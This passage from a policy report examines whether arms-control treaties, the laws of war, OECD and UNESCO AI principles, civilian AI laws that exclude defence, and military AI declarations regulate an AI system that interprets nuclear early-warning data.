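Such incidents led Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin to agree in 1998 to exchange early-warning data. Under a memorandum of June 2000, 16 Americans and 19 Russians were to staff a joint centre in Moscow around the clock and share what their countries' warning systems detected. If software in one country had reported a launch that the other's sensors did not show, the officers could have compared their data within minutes. A country that was attacking could have lied, so the centre would have been most useful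 against false alarms and launches by third countries.

The centre never opened. Talks stalled in 2001 over missile defence, funding, liability and taxes, and the two governments gave up after Russia violated a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined notification agreements have lasted, while broad and intrusive ones often fail. That is discouraging for a rule on warning software, because checking the software would mean examining the program that produces the detections, while the centre would have shown each side only the other's detections.

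### What New START counted

New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, was the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The treaty, whose text appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), allowed each country 700 deployed intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers, and 1,550 warheads on them. It also limited each country to 800 launchers and bombers in total, whether deployed or not. The warhead limit was about 30 percent below the previous treaty's ceiling of 2,200, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

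The two governments agreed to count each re-entry vehicle mounted on a missile as one warhead, and each bomber as one warhead however many bombs it could carry. Inspectors could visit missile, submarine and air bases to confirm the declared numbers and types of weapons. Each country also checked the other with its own satellites and other "national technical means", and Article X prohibited interfering with them or hiding weapons from them.

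The treaty did not cover software because its limits applied only to "strategic offensive arms", which do not include warning satellites, radars or command posts. Article II let each country decide the composition and structure of its own forces, and Article V permitted modernization. Either side could therefore install new software in a missile that the treaty already counted. Adding AI to a command post did not change any number that inspectors checked.

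Two clauses of New START came a little closer to covering AI. Under Article V, a party that believed a "new kind of strategic offensive arm" was emerging could raise it in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, a joint body. That might have allowed discussion of an autonomous nuclear-armed torpedo, but not of software that interprets radar data. Article VIII required a party to take steps to reassure the other if it determined that its own actions might lead to "ambiguous situations". The examples concerned the deployment and readiness of weapons, and again the state was to judge its own conduct.

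New START expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep observing its central limits for a year. Donald Trump called that a good idea, but the United States never formally replied (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, 2026). Trump said he wanted a new and better treaty. Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. That statement has no legal force. China refused to join disarmament talks "at this stage". Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that no treaty replaced New START.

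The expiry ended the legal limits, the right to inspect, the ban on interfering with the satellites that monitored compliance, and the commission. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that, for the first time since 1972, no treaty caps strategic nuclear weapons. Twelve non-nuclear-weapon states wrote in the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* (2026) that nuclear-weapon states now had no binding, verifiable agreement with one another on the size or deployment of their arsenals. Much of the verification had already stopped before the expiry. The two countries paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them, and Russia stopped implementing the treaty in February 2023.

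The expiry of New START changed nothing in law for the test case, because the treaty had never restricted warning software. It may matter indirectly, because a government that knows less about its rival's forces depends more on its own sensors and the programs that interpret them.

### The laws of war and nuclear weapons

The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, restrict how states fight, whatever weapons they use. Many of these rules are customary law, which binds all states, including the four nuclear-armed states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognize as such.

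The International Court of Justice considered how the laws of war apply to nuclear weapons in its 1996 advisory opinion. According to the United Nations summary, the judges found by eleven votes to three that international law contains no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons. They agreed unanimously that any use must comply with humanitarian law and with the UN Charter's rules on force. After a seven-to-seven tie, broken by the president's casting vote, the court held that using nuclear weapons would "generally be contrary" to the laws of war. In the same finding, it said it could not decide whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake.

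Three of the seven judges who opposed this finding had also voted against the finding that no general ban exists, so they wanted a stricter answer. The tie therefore did not mean that half the judges thought nuclear weapons lawful. But a leader in the test case who believes that hundreds of missiles are on their way would invoke the situation that the court left open, by saying that the state's survival is at stake.

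The International Court of Justice (1996) noted that the nuclear-weapon states that took part in its proceedings accepted, or at least did not dispute, that humanitarian law restricts them, so the argument is about what the law requires. Its central rule requires attackers to distinguish between civilians and military targets, and never to use weapons that cannot distinguish between them. Another rule forbids weapons that cause soldiers unnecessary suffering. Force used in self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate to the attack.

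The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes these laws, told the General Assembly in 2023 that it is "extremely doubtful" that anyone could ever use nuclear weapons lawfully. Many declarations on military AI promise that it will comply with humanitarian law. Su and colleagues, who quote the ICRC statement in their March 2025 paper, conclude that this promise may be redundant for nuclear weapons, since almost any use would break the law with or without AI. The promise also gives a government no way to tell an acceptable warning program from a dangerous one.

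### Weapons reviews under Article 36

One rule applies before a weapon is used. Additional Protocol I of 1977 supplements the Geneva Conventions, the main treaties on the protection of war victims. Its Article 36 requires a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France and North Korea are parties to the protocol. The United States, India, Pakistan and Israel are not, although the Pentagon reviews new weapons under its own rules.

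A program that steers a missile would very probably need a review. It is less clear that a program counts as a means or method of warfare if it only estimates whether an attack is under way. A lawyer could argue that it does, because the decision to fire depends on it. But the state would conduct its own review and would not have to publish the result. It would also be checking whether the law prohibits the program's use, not how often the program raises a false alarm.

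Britain and France have also limited how the protocol applies to them. When the United Kingdom ratified it in 1998, it declared that the protocol's new rules "apply exclusively to conventional weapons" and do not regulate or prohibit the use of nuclear weapons. The declaration appears in the ICRC's *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom*, and Hansard (1998), the parliamentary record, shows that the government drew particular attention to it. France made a similar declaration when it joined in 2001.

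The British wording covers only rules that the protocol introduced and leaves other international law in place. Britain therefore remains bound by the older customary duty to spare civilians, even when it uses nuclear weapons. But Article 36 was one of the new rules, so on the British view it does not require a review of a new warhead. The government could extend the same reasoning to software that exists only to support a nuclear launch.

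### Whether the laws of war require human judgment

Most of these rules concern who an attack is likely to kill, what the attacker gains, and whether a less harmful weapon would be enough. They barely regulate how a leader gathers information beforehand. A president who launches at a city breaks the law whether the decision follows a week of careful deliberation or a computer's advice.

Some lawyers counter that the rules inherently call for human judgment. Article 57 of the protocol requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military, and to weigh expected civilian deaths against the military advantage. That weighing depends on the circumstances and cannot easily be reduced to a formula. The same argument has come up in the international talks on autonomous weapons. If it is right, a leader who attacked on the basis of a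 score that nobody could explain would breach a legal duty, even if the score later proved correct.

This argument is good for software that chooses targets but weaker for the test case. Article 57 requires the attacker to verify the target, whereas the AI system in the test case estimates whether the other side has attacked at all, which is a question for the law of self-defence. The UN Charter recognizes the right to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a state that retaliated against an attack that never happened could at best plead an honest mistake. Lawyers disagree about whether this plea would succeed.

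The requirement of necessity gives the counter-argument some support even here. If a country's submarines would survive a first strike, its leader could wait for the first explosion before retaliating, and it is hard to see why a launch based on an unconfirmed estimate would be necessary. That reasoning limits what the leader may do with the estimate, but it sets no standard of accuracy for the system and does not require the state to test it.

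### The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons

The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) goes much further. Under Article 1, its parties undertake never to develop, test, produce, possess, transfer, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. They may not host another country's nuclear weapons or assist anyone in doing what the treaty forbids. The text does not mention AI, but its ban on all nuclear weapons includes any that use AI. A party could still use AI software in an early-warning radar, but it would have no nuclear weapons to launch in response to a warning.

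A nuclear-armed state can join the treaty before it has disarmed. Article 4 would then require it to take its weapons off operational status immediately and destroy them under a verified plan, by a deadline that the parties have set at no more than ten years. The test case would end on the first day, because no weapons would be ready to launch on warning.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) has been in force since January 2021 and has more than 70 parties. They scheduled their first review conference for 30 November to 4 December 2026 in New York, according to *TPNW First Review Conference* by ICAN, the campaign that promoted the ban. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. The United States, the United Kingdom and France announced on the day the treaty was adopted in 2017 that they did not intend ever to join.

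A treaty can help create customary law that also binds states outside it, but the 1996 opinion explains why the 2017 treaty is unlikely to do so. The judges recognised that a very large number of states wanted a ban, but found that other states' strong support for nuclear deterrence hindered the emergence of a customary rule. The nuclear-weapon states still rely on deterrence, and in 2018 all five rejected any claim that the treaty contributes to customary law.

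The treaty affects AI in existing arsenals most directly through its ban on assistance. Article 5 requires each party to prevent and punish prohibited activities by people under its jurisdiction, including company staff. Austria is a party, so if an Austrian firm knowingly wrote targeting software for another country's nuclear missiles, the Austrian government would very probably have to stop it. But most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, where the treaty does not apply.

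## The OECD and UNESCO texts on AI, and the exclusion of defence from civilian AI rules, 2019 to 2026

The binding rules on nuclear weapons barely deal with software, but governments have written separate rules for AI. Since 2019 they have agreed on principles at the OECD, the G20 and UNESCO, and the European Union has turned some of the same ideas into law. These texts call for much of what a critic of AI in nuclear early warning might want, such as testing, explanations, records of how a system reached its result, and a person who can overrule it. Whether any of this applies to a nuclear command depends on how each text treats armed forces. The OECD and UNESCO texts contain no military exception, but most of the later ones do.

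### The OECD principles

Ministers adopted the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* on 22 May 2019. It was the first AI standard agreed between governments. More than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions and universities helped prepare it. The OECD updated the Recommendation's definition of AI in November 2023 and revised its principles in May 2024, partly because of generative AI (programs that produce text, images and other content).

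There are five principles:

- AI should serve inclusive growth, well-being and the environment.
- Those who build or run it should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy.
- They should be open about what their systems can and cannot do and, where feasible, explain the outputs.
- Systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lives.
- The people and organizations behind a system should be accountable for it, which includes keeping records that allow others to trace an output and managing risks at every stage.

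A second part advises governments on matters such as research funding, retraining workers and common technical standards.

The 2024 revision of the OECD text added the clause most relevant to weapons. Under that clause, mechanisms should exist, "as appropriate", to override, repair or safely take out of service an AI system that risks causing "undue harm" or behaves in an undesired way.

The recommendation does not mention military use, and it does not exempt armed forces. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", and an estimate that an attack is under way is a prediction. "AI actors" include any organization that deploys or operates AI, so a defence ministry could be one. But nothing suggests that the recommendation was written with defence ministries in mind. The OECD deals with economic and social policy,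 and the recommendation asks governments to pay special attention to small and medium-sized companies. Its examples of risk are bias and threats to human rights, safety, security, privacy, labour rights and intellectual property. The closest reference to military use is in the background note, which lists "security" among the sectors that use AI. A government could therefore reasonably read the principles as covering its armed forces or as leaving them out.

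OECD recommendations are not legally binding. The OECD describes them as political commitments and expects adhering governments to "do their best" to carry them out. *AI Watch*, a tracker run by the law firm White & Case, counted 46 adhering governments in July 2021, including some outside the OECD. Four nuclear-armed states are OECD members: the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Israel.

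An OECD committee follows up on the recommendation by reporting to the organization's Council. The first report (OECD, 2024) assessed how governments were using the recommendation and set out governments' views on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. It concluded that governments were implementing the text and that it needed updating, which led to the 2024 revision. The next report is due by 2029, and later ones at least every ten years. The OECD also runs an online database where governments can describe their AI policies. The OECD has no inspectors, and nobody rules on whether a government has complied.

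### How the principles reached China, Russia and India

Within weeks, the G20, a forum of large economies, took up the OECD's five principles in its own G20 AI Principles, which its leaders welcomed at their Osaka summit in June 2019. This brought in China, Russia and India, which do not belong to the OECD. Together, the two texts cover seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Pakistan and North Korea, which are in neither group.

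The G20 principles are not binding either, and they also do not mention military use. They reproduce the OECD wording of 2019, so they lack the clause on overriding a harmful system that the OECD added in 2024. The 2019 wording mentions safeguards such as a "capacity for human determination", but the form they take depends on the context.

In the G20's Osaka text, China and Russia accepted at the level of heads of government that AI systems should be robust and safe and that someone should be accountable for them. Diplomats could quote the text if either country argued that reliability was a purely Western concern. It has no further diplomatic use, because the G20 has no permanent staff to follow up on the principles, and China or Russia could reply that a forum on the world economy was never discussing missile warning.

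### What UNESCO's members adopted

UNESCO's text is longer than the OECD's and comes from an organization with many more members. UNESCO's General Conference, in which every member has a vote, adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) on 23 November 2021, and the organization published it the following year. All 193 members at the time accepted it, according to the New Zealand National Commission for UNESCO's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*.

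The recommendation starts from four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity, and peaceful and just societies. It makes these more concrete in ten principles, which include doing no harm, safety, privacy, human oversight and accountability. It then gives advice on eleven policy areas, which include data, education, health, work and gender but not defence.

The recommendation is unusually direct about governments' own use of AI, addressing states "both as AI actors" and as regulators. It recommends that public authorities assess their existing and planned systems, starting with whether using AI is appropriate at all. It also recommends that governments adopt procedures for ethical impact assessments, which examine a system's likely effects on people's rights and on society. The assessments should include outside review and be open to the public "where appropriate".

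UNESCO promised two tools, both only for "interested" states. One is a readiness assessment, in which a country examines whether its laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure allow it to carry out the recommendation. The other is a method for the ethical impact assessments. Governments are supposed to monitor their own policies on AI ethics, in line with their "specific conditions" and constitutions, and "may wish to consider" setting up an ethics commission or an observatory. The only legal duties are the procedural ones in UNESCO's constitution, and a government could meet its duty to report by covering only its schools and hospitals.

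During the final negotiations in June 2021, Russia objected that the section on monitoring put too much emphasis on evaluation, which it did not consider UNESCO's job, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021). Russia also proposed adding "on a voluntary basis" to the sentence that recommends the text to governments. Several delegations thought the words were redundant in a non-binding document, but they accepted them.

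When UNESCO adopted the recommendation in 2021, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states were members. The United States and Israel had left at the end of 2018, though American officials followed the talks as observers. The United States rejoined in July 2023, but Israel has not. In July 2025 the Trump administration announced that the country would leave again, and under UNESCO's constitution the withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026. As of early December 2026, the recommendation still addresses eight of the nine states, and from January it will address seven.

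### The passages on life and death

Two sentences in UNESCO's recommendation would bear directly on nuclear weapons if governments took them literally. Under the principle of doing no harm, "final human determination should apply" wherever a decision may be irreversible, hard to reverse, or a matter of life and death. Under the principle of human oversight, "life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems" as a rule.

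Few decisions, if any, fit this description better than a nuclear launch. A ballistic missile cannot be called back, and the decision may kill millions. Russia, China, India, Pakistan and North Korea were all members of UNESCO when it adopted these passages. In that respect the passages have broader support among nuclear-armed states than the promise of human control that Britain, France and the United States made at the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in 2022.

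Governments also strengthened this part. A group of 24 independent experts wrote the first draft of UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which UNESCO circulated in September 2020. In that draft, final human determination applied only to life-and-death decisions. The draft did not mention irreversible decisions, and it lacked the sentence against ceding life-and-death decisions to AI. It also described humans who "would have to rely" on AI for reasons of efficacy, which the final text changed to "would choose to".

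The adopted text has firmer language on life and death than the experts' draft, but other changes narrowed its scope. The draft addressed "ethical issues related to AI" without qualification, while the adopted text addresses them only "to the extent that they are within UNESCO's mandate". The draft also listed "weaponization" among the ethical issues that AI raises. The adopted list instead has "security and policing" and "dual use" (technology with both civilian and military applications). The rapporteur did not record who had asked for these changes or why.

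The two sentences impose no duty on a nuclear command, because they use "should" and governments apply the recommendation voluntarily. "As a rule" allows exceptions, and each government decides when one is justified. A closing paragraph says that nothing in the recommendation alters states' "obligations or rights under international law", and a nuclear-armed state would count self-defence among those rights.

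Even if the wording were binding, it would require only that a human make the final decision, and every nuclear-armed state would say that a human already does. In the test case, the leader hears the system's estimate and then decides, so the leader has not ceded the decision. A leader who always did what the estimate implied would also comply.

### Whether the UNESCO text covers armed forces

Unlike the OECD, UNESCO limited its text to issues within its mandate, but this limit does not mention the military. Whether the text covers military AI therefore depends on what UNESCO's mandate includes.

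There is a reasonable case that UNESCO's recommendation covers military AI. UNESCO's constitutional purpose is to contribute to "peace and security", and it has worked on the ethics of science for decades. The recommendation's aims include encouraging the "peaceful use of AI systems", a phrase absent from the experts' draft. It states that AI should not threaten "the coexistence between humans". It also uses the term "dual use", which would make little sense in a document that had nothing to do with the armed forces.

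The case against relies on UNESCO's mandate to contribute to peace by promoting cooperation in education, science, culture and communication, which the recommendation calls its central domains. The recommendation's examples of sensitive government uses of AI cover law enforcement, welfare, employment, the media, health care and the courts, but not the armed forces.

The negotiating record partly supports each side. Several states, Iran most insistently, wanted the text to condemn "unilateral coercive measures", which usually means economic sanctions. The majority refused because this was a matter of international law and security "beyond the mandate of UNESCO". By the same reasoning, nuclear command would be well outside it. But when a few states asked for more references to "peace, security and stability", UNESCO's rapporteur noted that they were refused because the text already covered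 these subjects sufficiently.

On balance, a government that regards its nuclear forces as outside the recommendation has the better argument, but that argument rests on context and another government could contest it. People outside the negotiations also doubted that the text settled anything about weapons. Common Dreams' *UNESCO Members Adopt First Global AI Ethics Agreement* (2021) quotes a technology ethicist who welcomed the agreement as "a good step" and said that a ban on autonomous weapons was still needed.

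### The test case under the two texts

If both texts applied to the AI system that interprets early-warning data, then under the OECD principles its owner should make it robust, keep records of its data and decisions, and manage its risks throughout its life. A military that followed this advice would have a safer system. But the text sets no limit on false alarms. It requires only that systems do not pose "unreasonable" risks, and repeatedly adds that measures should be appropriate to the context. The override clause would add nothing new, since the leader is already free to disregard the system's estimate.

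The OECD's transparency principle shows that the text was not written with nuclear weapons in mind. It calls for people harmed by an AI system to receive enough information to challenge its output. In the test case, those people live in the country that the system has wrongly identified as an attacker. They do not know that the system exists, and they would have perhaps half an hour to challenge its output.

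UNESCO's text would require more. Under it, users should receive a "meaningful explanation" when an AI application's effects on them are lasting or carry serious risk. In the test case, the leader would be given the reasons for the system's estimate that an attack is under way, such as which satellites detected what, and not just a percentage. This addresses the central difficulty of the test case, which is that the leader has little other information to check the estimate against. A good explanation would also be difficult to produce, because of the "black box" problem that Su and colleagues describe.

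Under another passage, transparency "may also require the sharing of code or datasets" where there are serious threats to human rights. Read literally, this could mean that a state has to show its software to a rival. During the negotiations, Singapore pointed out that the passage does not specify with whom the code should be shared, and warned that such a general requirement could compromise cybersecurity. The text elsewhere allows governments to balance transparency against safety and security, and any defence ministry would do so. The test-case state, which has told nobody about its system, could cite the text to defend that choice.

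| Question | OECD recommendation | UNESCO recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Does it cover the test case? | Its definitions fit, but it is silent on military use | Its definitions fit, but only within UNESCO's mandate |
| Whom does it address? | Adhering governments and everyone who develops or uses AI, with four nuclear-armed states among the governments | Member states, and through them companies and others, with eight nuclear-armed states until 31 December 2026 |
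| What does it require? | Politically, safe and accountable systems that people can override | Politically, a final human decision and a meaningful explanation |
| How can others check? | Periodic reports on policy, no inspection | National reports and voluntary assessments, no inspection |

No government has to tell the OECD or UNESCO about a military AI system, and neither organization has any means of finding one.

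### Laws and resolutions that exclude defence

The UNESCO and OECD texts on AI do not make clear whether they apply to armed forces, but the main civilian texts since 2024 explicitly exclude defence.

The most detailed of these texts is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which binds companies and public bodies and enforces its rules with fines. Under Article 2, it does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, regardless of whether the user is an army or a private contractor, or whether the system began as a civilian product. If a company sells the same system to an air force and an airline, the act covers it, and if an army's system is later used for disaster relief, the act applies to that use.

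France is the only nuclear-armed state in the EU, so the act's exclusion of defence affects one nuclear arsenal. But the act gives an idea of what a binding rule on the test case might look like. For civilian systems that it classifies as high-risk, it requires risk management, suitable training data, automatic logs, and appropriate levels of accuracy, which the provider must declare. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits and stay alert to "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. When a system identifies people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, the general rule is that nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for the police and border authorities. Because the act excludes defence, it would give no comparable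 protection to a French leader who received a computer's estimate of a nuclear attack.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law creates legal duties for the states that ratify it. Britain, Israel, the United States and the EU signed on the first day. Article 3 excludes matters relating to "national defence". Under a separate paragraph, parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, as long as those activities respect international law, a condition that the defence exclusion lacks.

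The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI governance, 78/265, without a vote in March 2024. The United States proposed it, and more than 120 states co-sponsored it. The resolution calls for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI but limits that phrase to systems in the "non-military domain". A Chinese-led resolution on helping developing countries build their AI capacity, adopted that July, has the same limit. The Assembly has addressed military AI in separate resolutions.

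The AI bodies that the UN has created since then are also limited to non-military matters. In August 2025 the General Assembly set the terms for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, made up of 40 experts, and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel is to summarize research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, without prescribing policies. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) nevertheless lists the panel among the efforts to understand what civilian AI means for peace and security. This is compatible with the panel's limits. It may not assess a missile-warning program, but it could report on how often people defer to AI output presented with high confidence, which would matter in a command post as much as in a hospital.

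### The Second Committee vote of November 2026

The latest text with this limit divided the UN, though not over the military. In late November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions, approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports these figures from the UN's press release, while the Russian daily Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) gives 42 abstentions.

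Russia introduced the draft, and Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. According to EconoTimes, the draft confirms that the UN should bring governments together on how non-military AI can serve development. It also addresses support for the scientific panel and the global dialogue, and calls for respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, presented it as a text for countries that want a digital future free from the dictates of a few states and corporations. He accused Western governments of using pretexts to delay important decisions.

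The objections EconoTimes reports were about other things. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Britain said the vote itself proved the lack of consensus. Ireland, on behalf of the EU, complained that the text departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said their objections were mainly procedural. Mexico voted in favour but asked for respect for the existing mandates of the panel and the dialogue, and Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secured funding to take part in the next dialogue.

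None of these governments is reported to have objected to the exclusion of military AI. Russia and North Korea, both nuclear-armed, sponsored the draft containing that exclusion, and the United States and Britain opposed the draft for unrelated reasons. The states disagreed about who should lead the discussion of civilian AI, but they seem to have accepted leaving weapons out. The full General Assembly was due to consider the draft in December. Its adoption would not legally bind any state or change anything for nuclear forces.

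The table compares the texts by how they treat the armed forces.

| Text | Legal force | Military use | Nuclear-armed states involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD recommendation, 2019, revised 2024 | Non-binding | Silent | United States, United Kingdom, France, Israel |
| G20 AI Principles, 2019 | Non-binding | Silent | United States, United Kingdom, France, Russia, China, India |
| UNESCO recommendation, 2021 | Non-binding | No express exclusion, but limited to UNESCO's mandate | All except Israel; the United States until 31 December 2026 |
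| General Assembly resolution 78/265, 2024 | Non-binding | Excluded | All nine, as UN members |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Binding | Excluded if the purpose is exclusively military, defence or national security | France |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Binding on states that ratify | Excluded | Signed by the United States, United Kingdom and Israel, and by the EU |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue, 2025 | No rules for states | Excluded | All nine, as UN members |
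| Second Committee draft, 2026 | Non-binding if adopted | Excluded | All nine, as UN members |

Rules on nuclear command would be easier to develop from a text that does not mention defence than from one that excludes it. The OECD's members could agree that their principles also apply to armed forces without changing the text, whereas the parties to the Council of Europe's convention would have to amend it.

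### Why drafters leave defence out

Civilian AI rules most often exclude defence because the organization that writes them has no authority over it. The Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 places national defence outside its scope, and its 2024 convention on AI repeats the rule almost word for word. The EU's founding treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. At the UN, the First Committee handles disarmament, and a Second Committee text that addressed it would invite objections for that reason alone.

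Drafters also exclude defence because it makes agreement easier. The resolution of March 2024 could attract more than 120 co-sponsors and no votes against because it placed no requirements on armed forces. If the American delegation had included military AI, it would have had to settle what human control means and whether autonomous weapons need a treaty. States had already been arguing about autonomous weapons in Geneva for a decade, and safeguards for civilian AI might have been delayed until they agreed.

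Third, civilian rules depend on openness. A bank's customer can ask why a program refused a loan, and a regulator can demand the bank's records. An early-warning centre cannot publish how its software works without helping an enemy to deceive it. This need for secrecy is an obstacle to public disclosure, but a weaker reason for having no rule at all. A state could still require reviewers with security clearance to test the software and report to its leaders. The EU's AI Act already does something similar for police and border authorities, whose high-risk systems go into a non-public part of the EU register.

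The EU gives a further reason in the preamble to the AI Act, which calls public international law the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force and in other military activities. This division is sensible in principle, because a product-safety regulator is badly placed to answer questions about targeting and escalation, but it works only if international law supplies the military rules. The accident agreements, arms treaties and laws of war do not set a standard for a warning program, and the newer talks on military AI have produced no binding rule for one either. Bruun and colleagues found that many of the international conversations on AI and security in 2025 were still about agreeing terms and identifying concerns. When UN members met in Geneva to discuss military AI in 2026, they mostly discussed conventional operations, although some participants warned of the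 dangers in nuclear command, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*.

### One model, two kinds of user

Excluding defence from civilian rules is easiest to justify when civilian and military technology differ, as they mostly do for radars and warheads. AI companies, however, sell the same general-purpose models to both civilian and military customers. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to 200 million dollars each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, all of which also sell their models to the public. *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Unal and Richard, 2024), a paper for the UN's disarmament office, warns that states as well as armed groups could divert civilian AI to malicious ends. It says researchers should learn early in their careers how armed forces might misuse their work.

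Critics of the exclusions conclude that a line between civilian and military AI cannot be maintained. A model might pass unchanged from an office to an intelligence unit and then to a warning centre, and at some point the protections would stop applying. The drafters answer that the exclusions apply to uses of a model. A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has to document it and, for the most powerful models, also assess and reduce serious risks. These duties still apply when one of the customers is an army, so the army benefits from the civilian tests.

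That answer is partly right, but the tests were designed for other purposes. A company that checks whether its model invents legal citations learns little about how the model would interpret an infrared signal during a crisis. The armed force would also connect the model to its own sensors and perhaps train it further on secret data. Most of what could go wrong in the test case would arise at that stage, which the exclusion places outside the civilian rules.

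The preamble to the EU's AI Act lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among those that companies offering the most powerful models in Europe should consider, including the risk that a model makes it easier to develop or acquire such weapons. The act does not call for nuclear-armed governments to consider whether the same models should advise on using nuclear weapons.

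## Non-binding declarations on military AI and nuclear launch, 2021 to 2024

Governments have dealt with military AI in separate texts, none of them binding. From 2022, several of these texts included the same sentence on nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States wrote it as a promise about their own arsenals. The United States then tried to make it a guideline for all states and gave up, but about 60 states accepted it at a summit in Seoul in 2024. China did not, though two months later it agreed to a shorter sentence that covers less.

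### China's position paper of 2021

The earliest of these texts is a position paper on military AI that China submitted in December 2021 to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. It contains no sentence about nuclear weapons. According to a March 2025 paper by Su and colleagues, the Chinese text declares that military AI "shall never be used as a tool to start a war or pursue hegemony". It also opposes using an advantage in AI to undermine other countries' sovereignty and territorial security. It proposes that each state train its operators, restrict the military use of AI data and set up a mechanism that keeps humans accountable.

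This was a national position paper, so it had no endorsers and no follow-up procedure. It bans starting wars with AI, and in the test case, a leader who launched on a false alarm would start a nuclear war. But the owner of the warning system would argue that it had installed the system to detect an attack, not as a tool of aggression.

### The British, French and American promise of 2022

In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a working paper dated 29 July 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing ...". The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference opened three days later.

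Because the paper does not mention AI, its promise applies to any machine, including the rule-based warning software that these states have used for decades. The three governments also described the promise as "consistent with long-standing policy", so by their own account it required no change in practice.

Another promise in the same list is almost as relevant to the test case. The three states said they would continue to give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis". A government can give leaders more time by not depending on launching its own missiles before incoming ones land. It could also try to do so by analysing warning data faster, which is one of the main arguments for using AI in that analysis.

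Russia and China did not join. Russia was especially unlikely to, because the paper condemned the invasion of Ukraine and Russia's "reckless nuclear actions". The three governments offered their list for the conference to endorse, but the conference ended without a final document, so the promise was politically binding only on its sponsors.

### The Hague, February 2023

The Netherlands and South Korea held the first REAIM summit in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. Its Call to Action (REAIM, 2023) does not mention nuclear weapons. Supporters of the text pledge to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable" for decisions when they use AI. They acknowledge that armed forces may be at a disadvantage if they adopt AI too late and may cause inadvertent harm if they adopt it too early.

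The Call to Action asks for human oversight of AI "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". This fits the test case well, since a leader with a few minutes and a single estimate is about as constrained as a human overseer can be. But the text proposes no measures to address these limits, such as a minimum time for review or a second source of information.

Fifty-seven governments supported the Call to Action, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law. The supporters included the United States, China, Britain and France, but not India or Israel. The organizers had not invited Russia. A second summit followed.

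### How the American declaration lost its nuclear sentence

At the same summit, the US State Department presented its own draft, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The draft repeated the sentence from the 2022 working paper but changed its opening to "States should maintain human control and involvement", as the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* reported. In the working paper, three governments had written "we will" about their own weapons, while the draft used the weaker "should" and addressed every state, including the great majority that have no nuclear weapons.

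No other government publicly endorsed the draft. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) called it a positive signal but an inadequate response to the dangers of military AI. An official of Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, described the draft as "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years".

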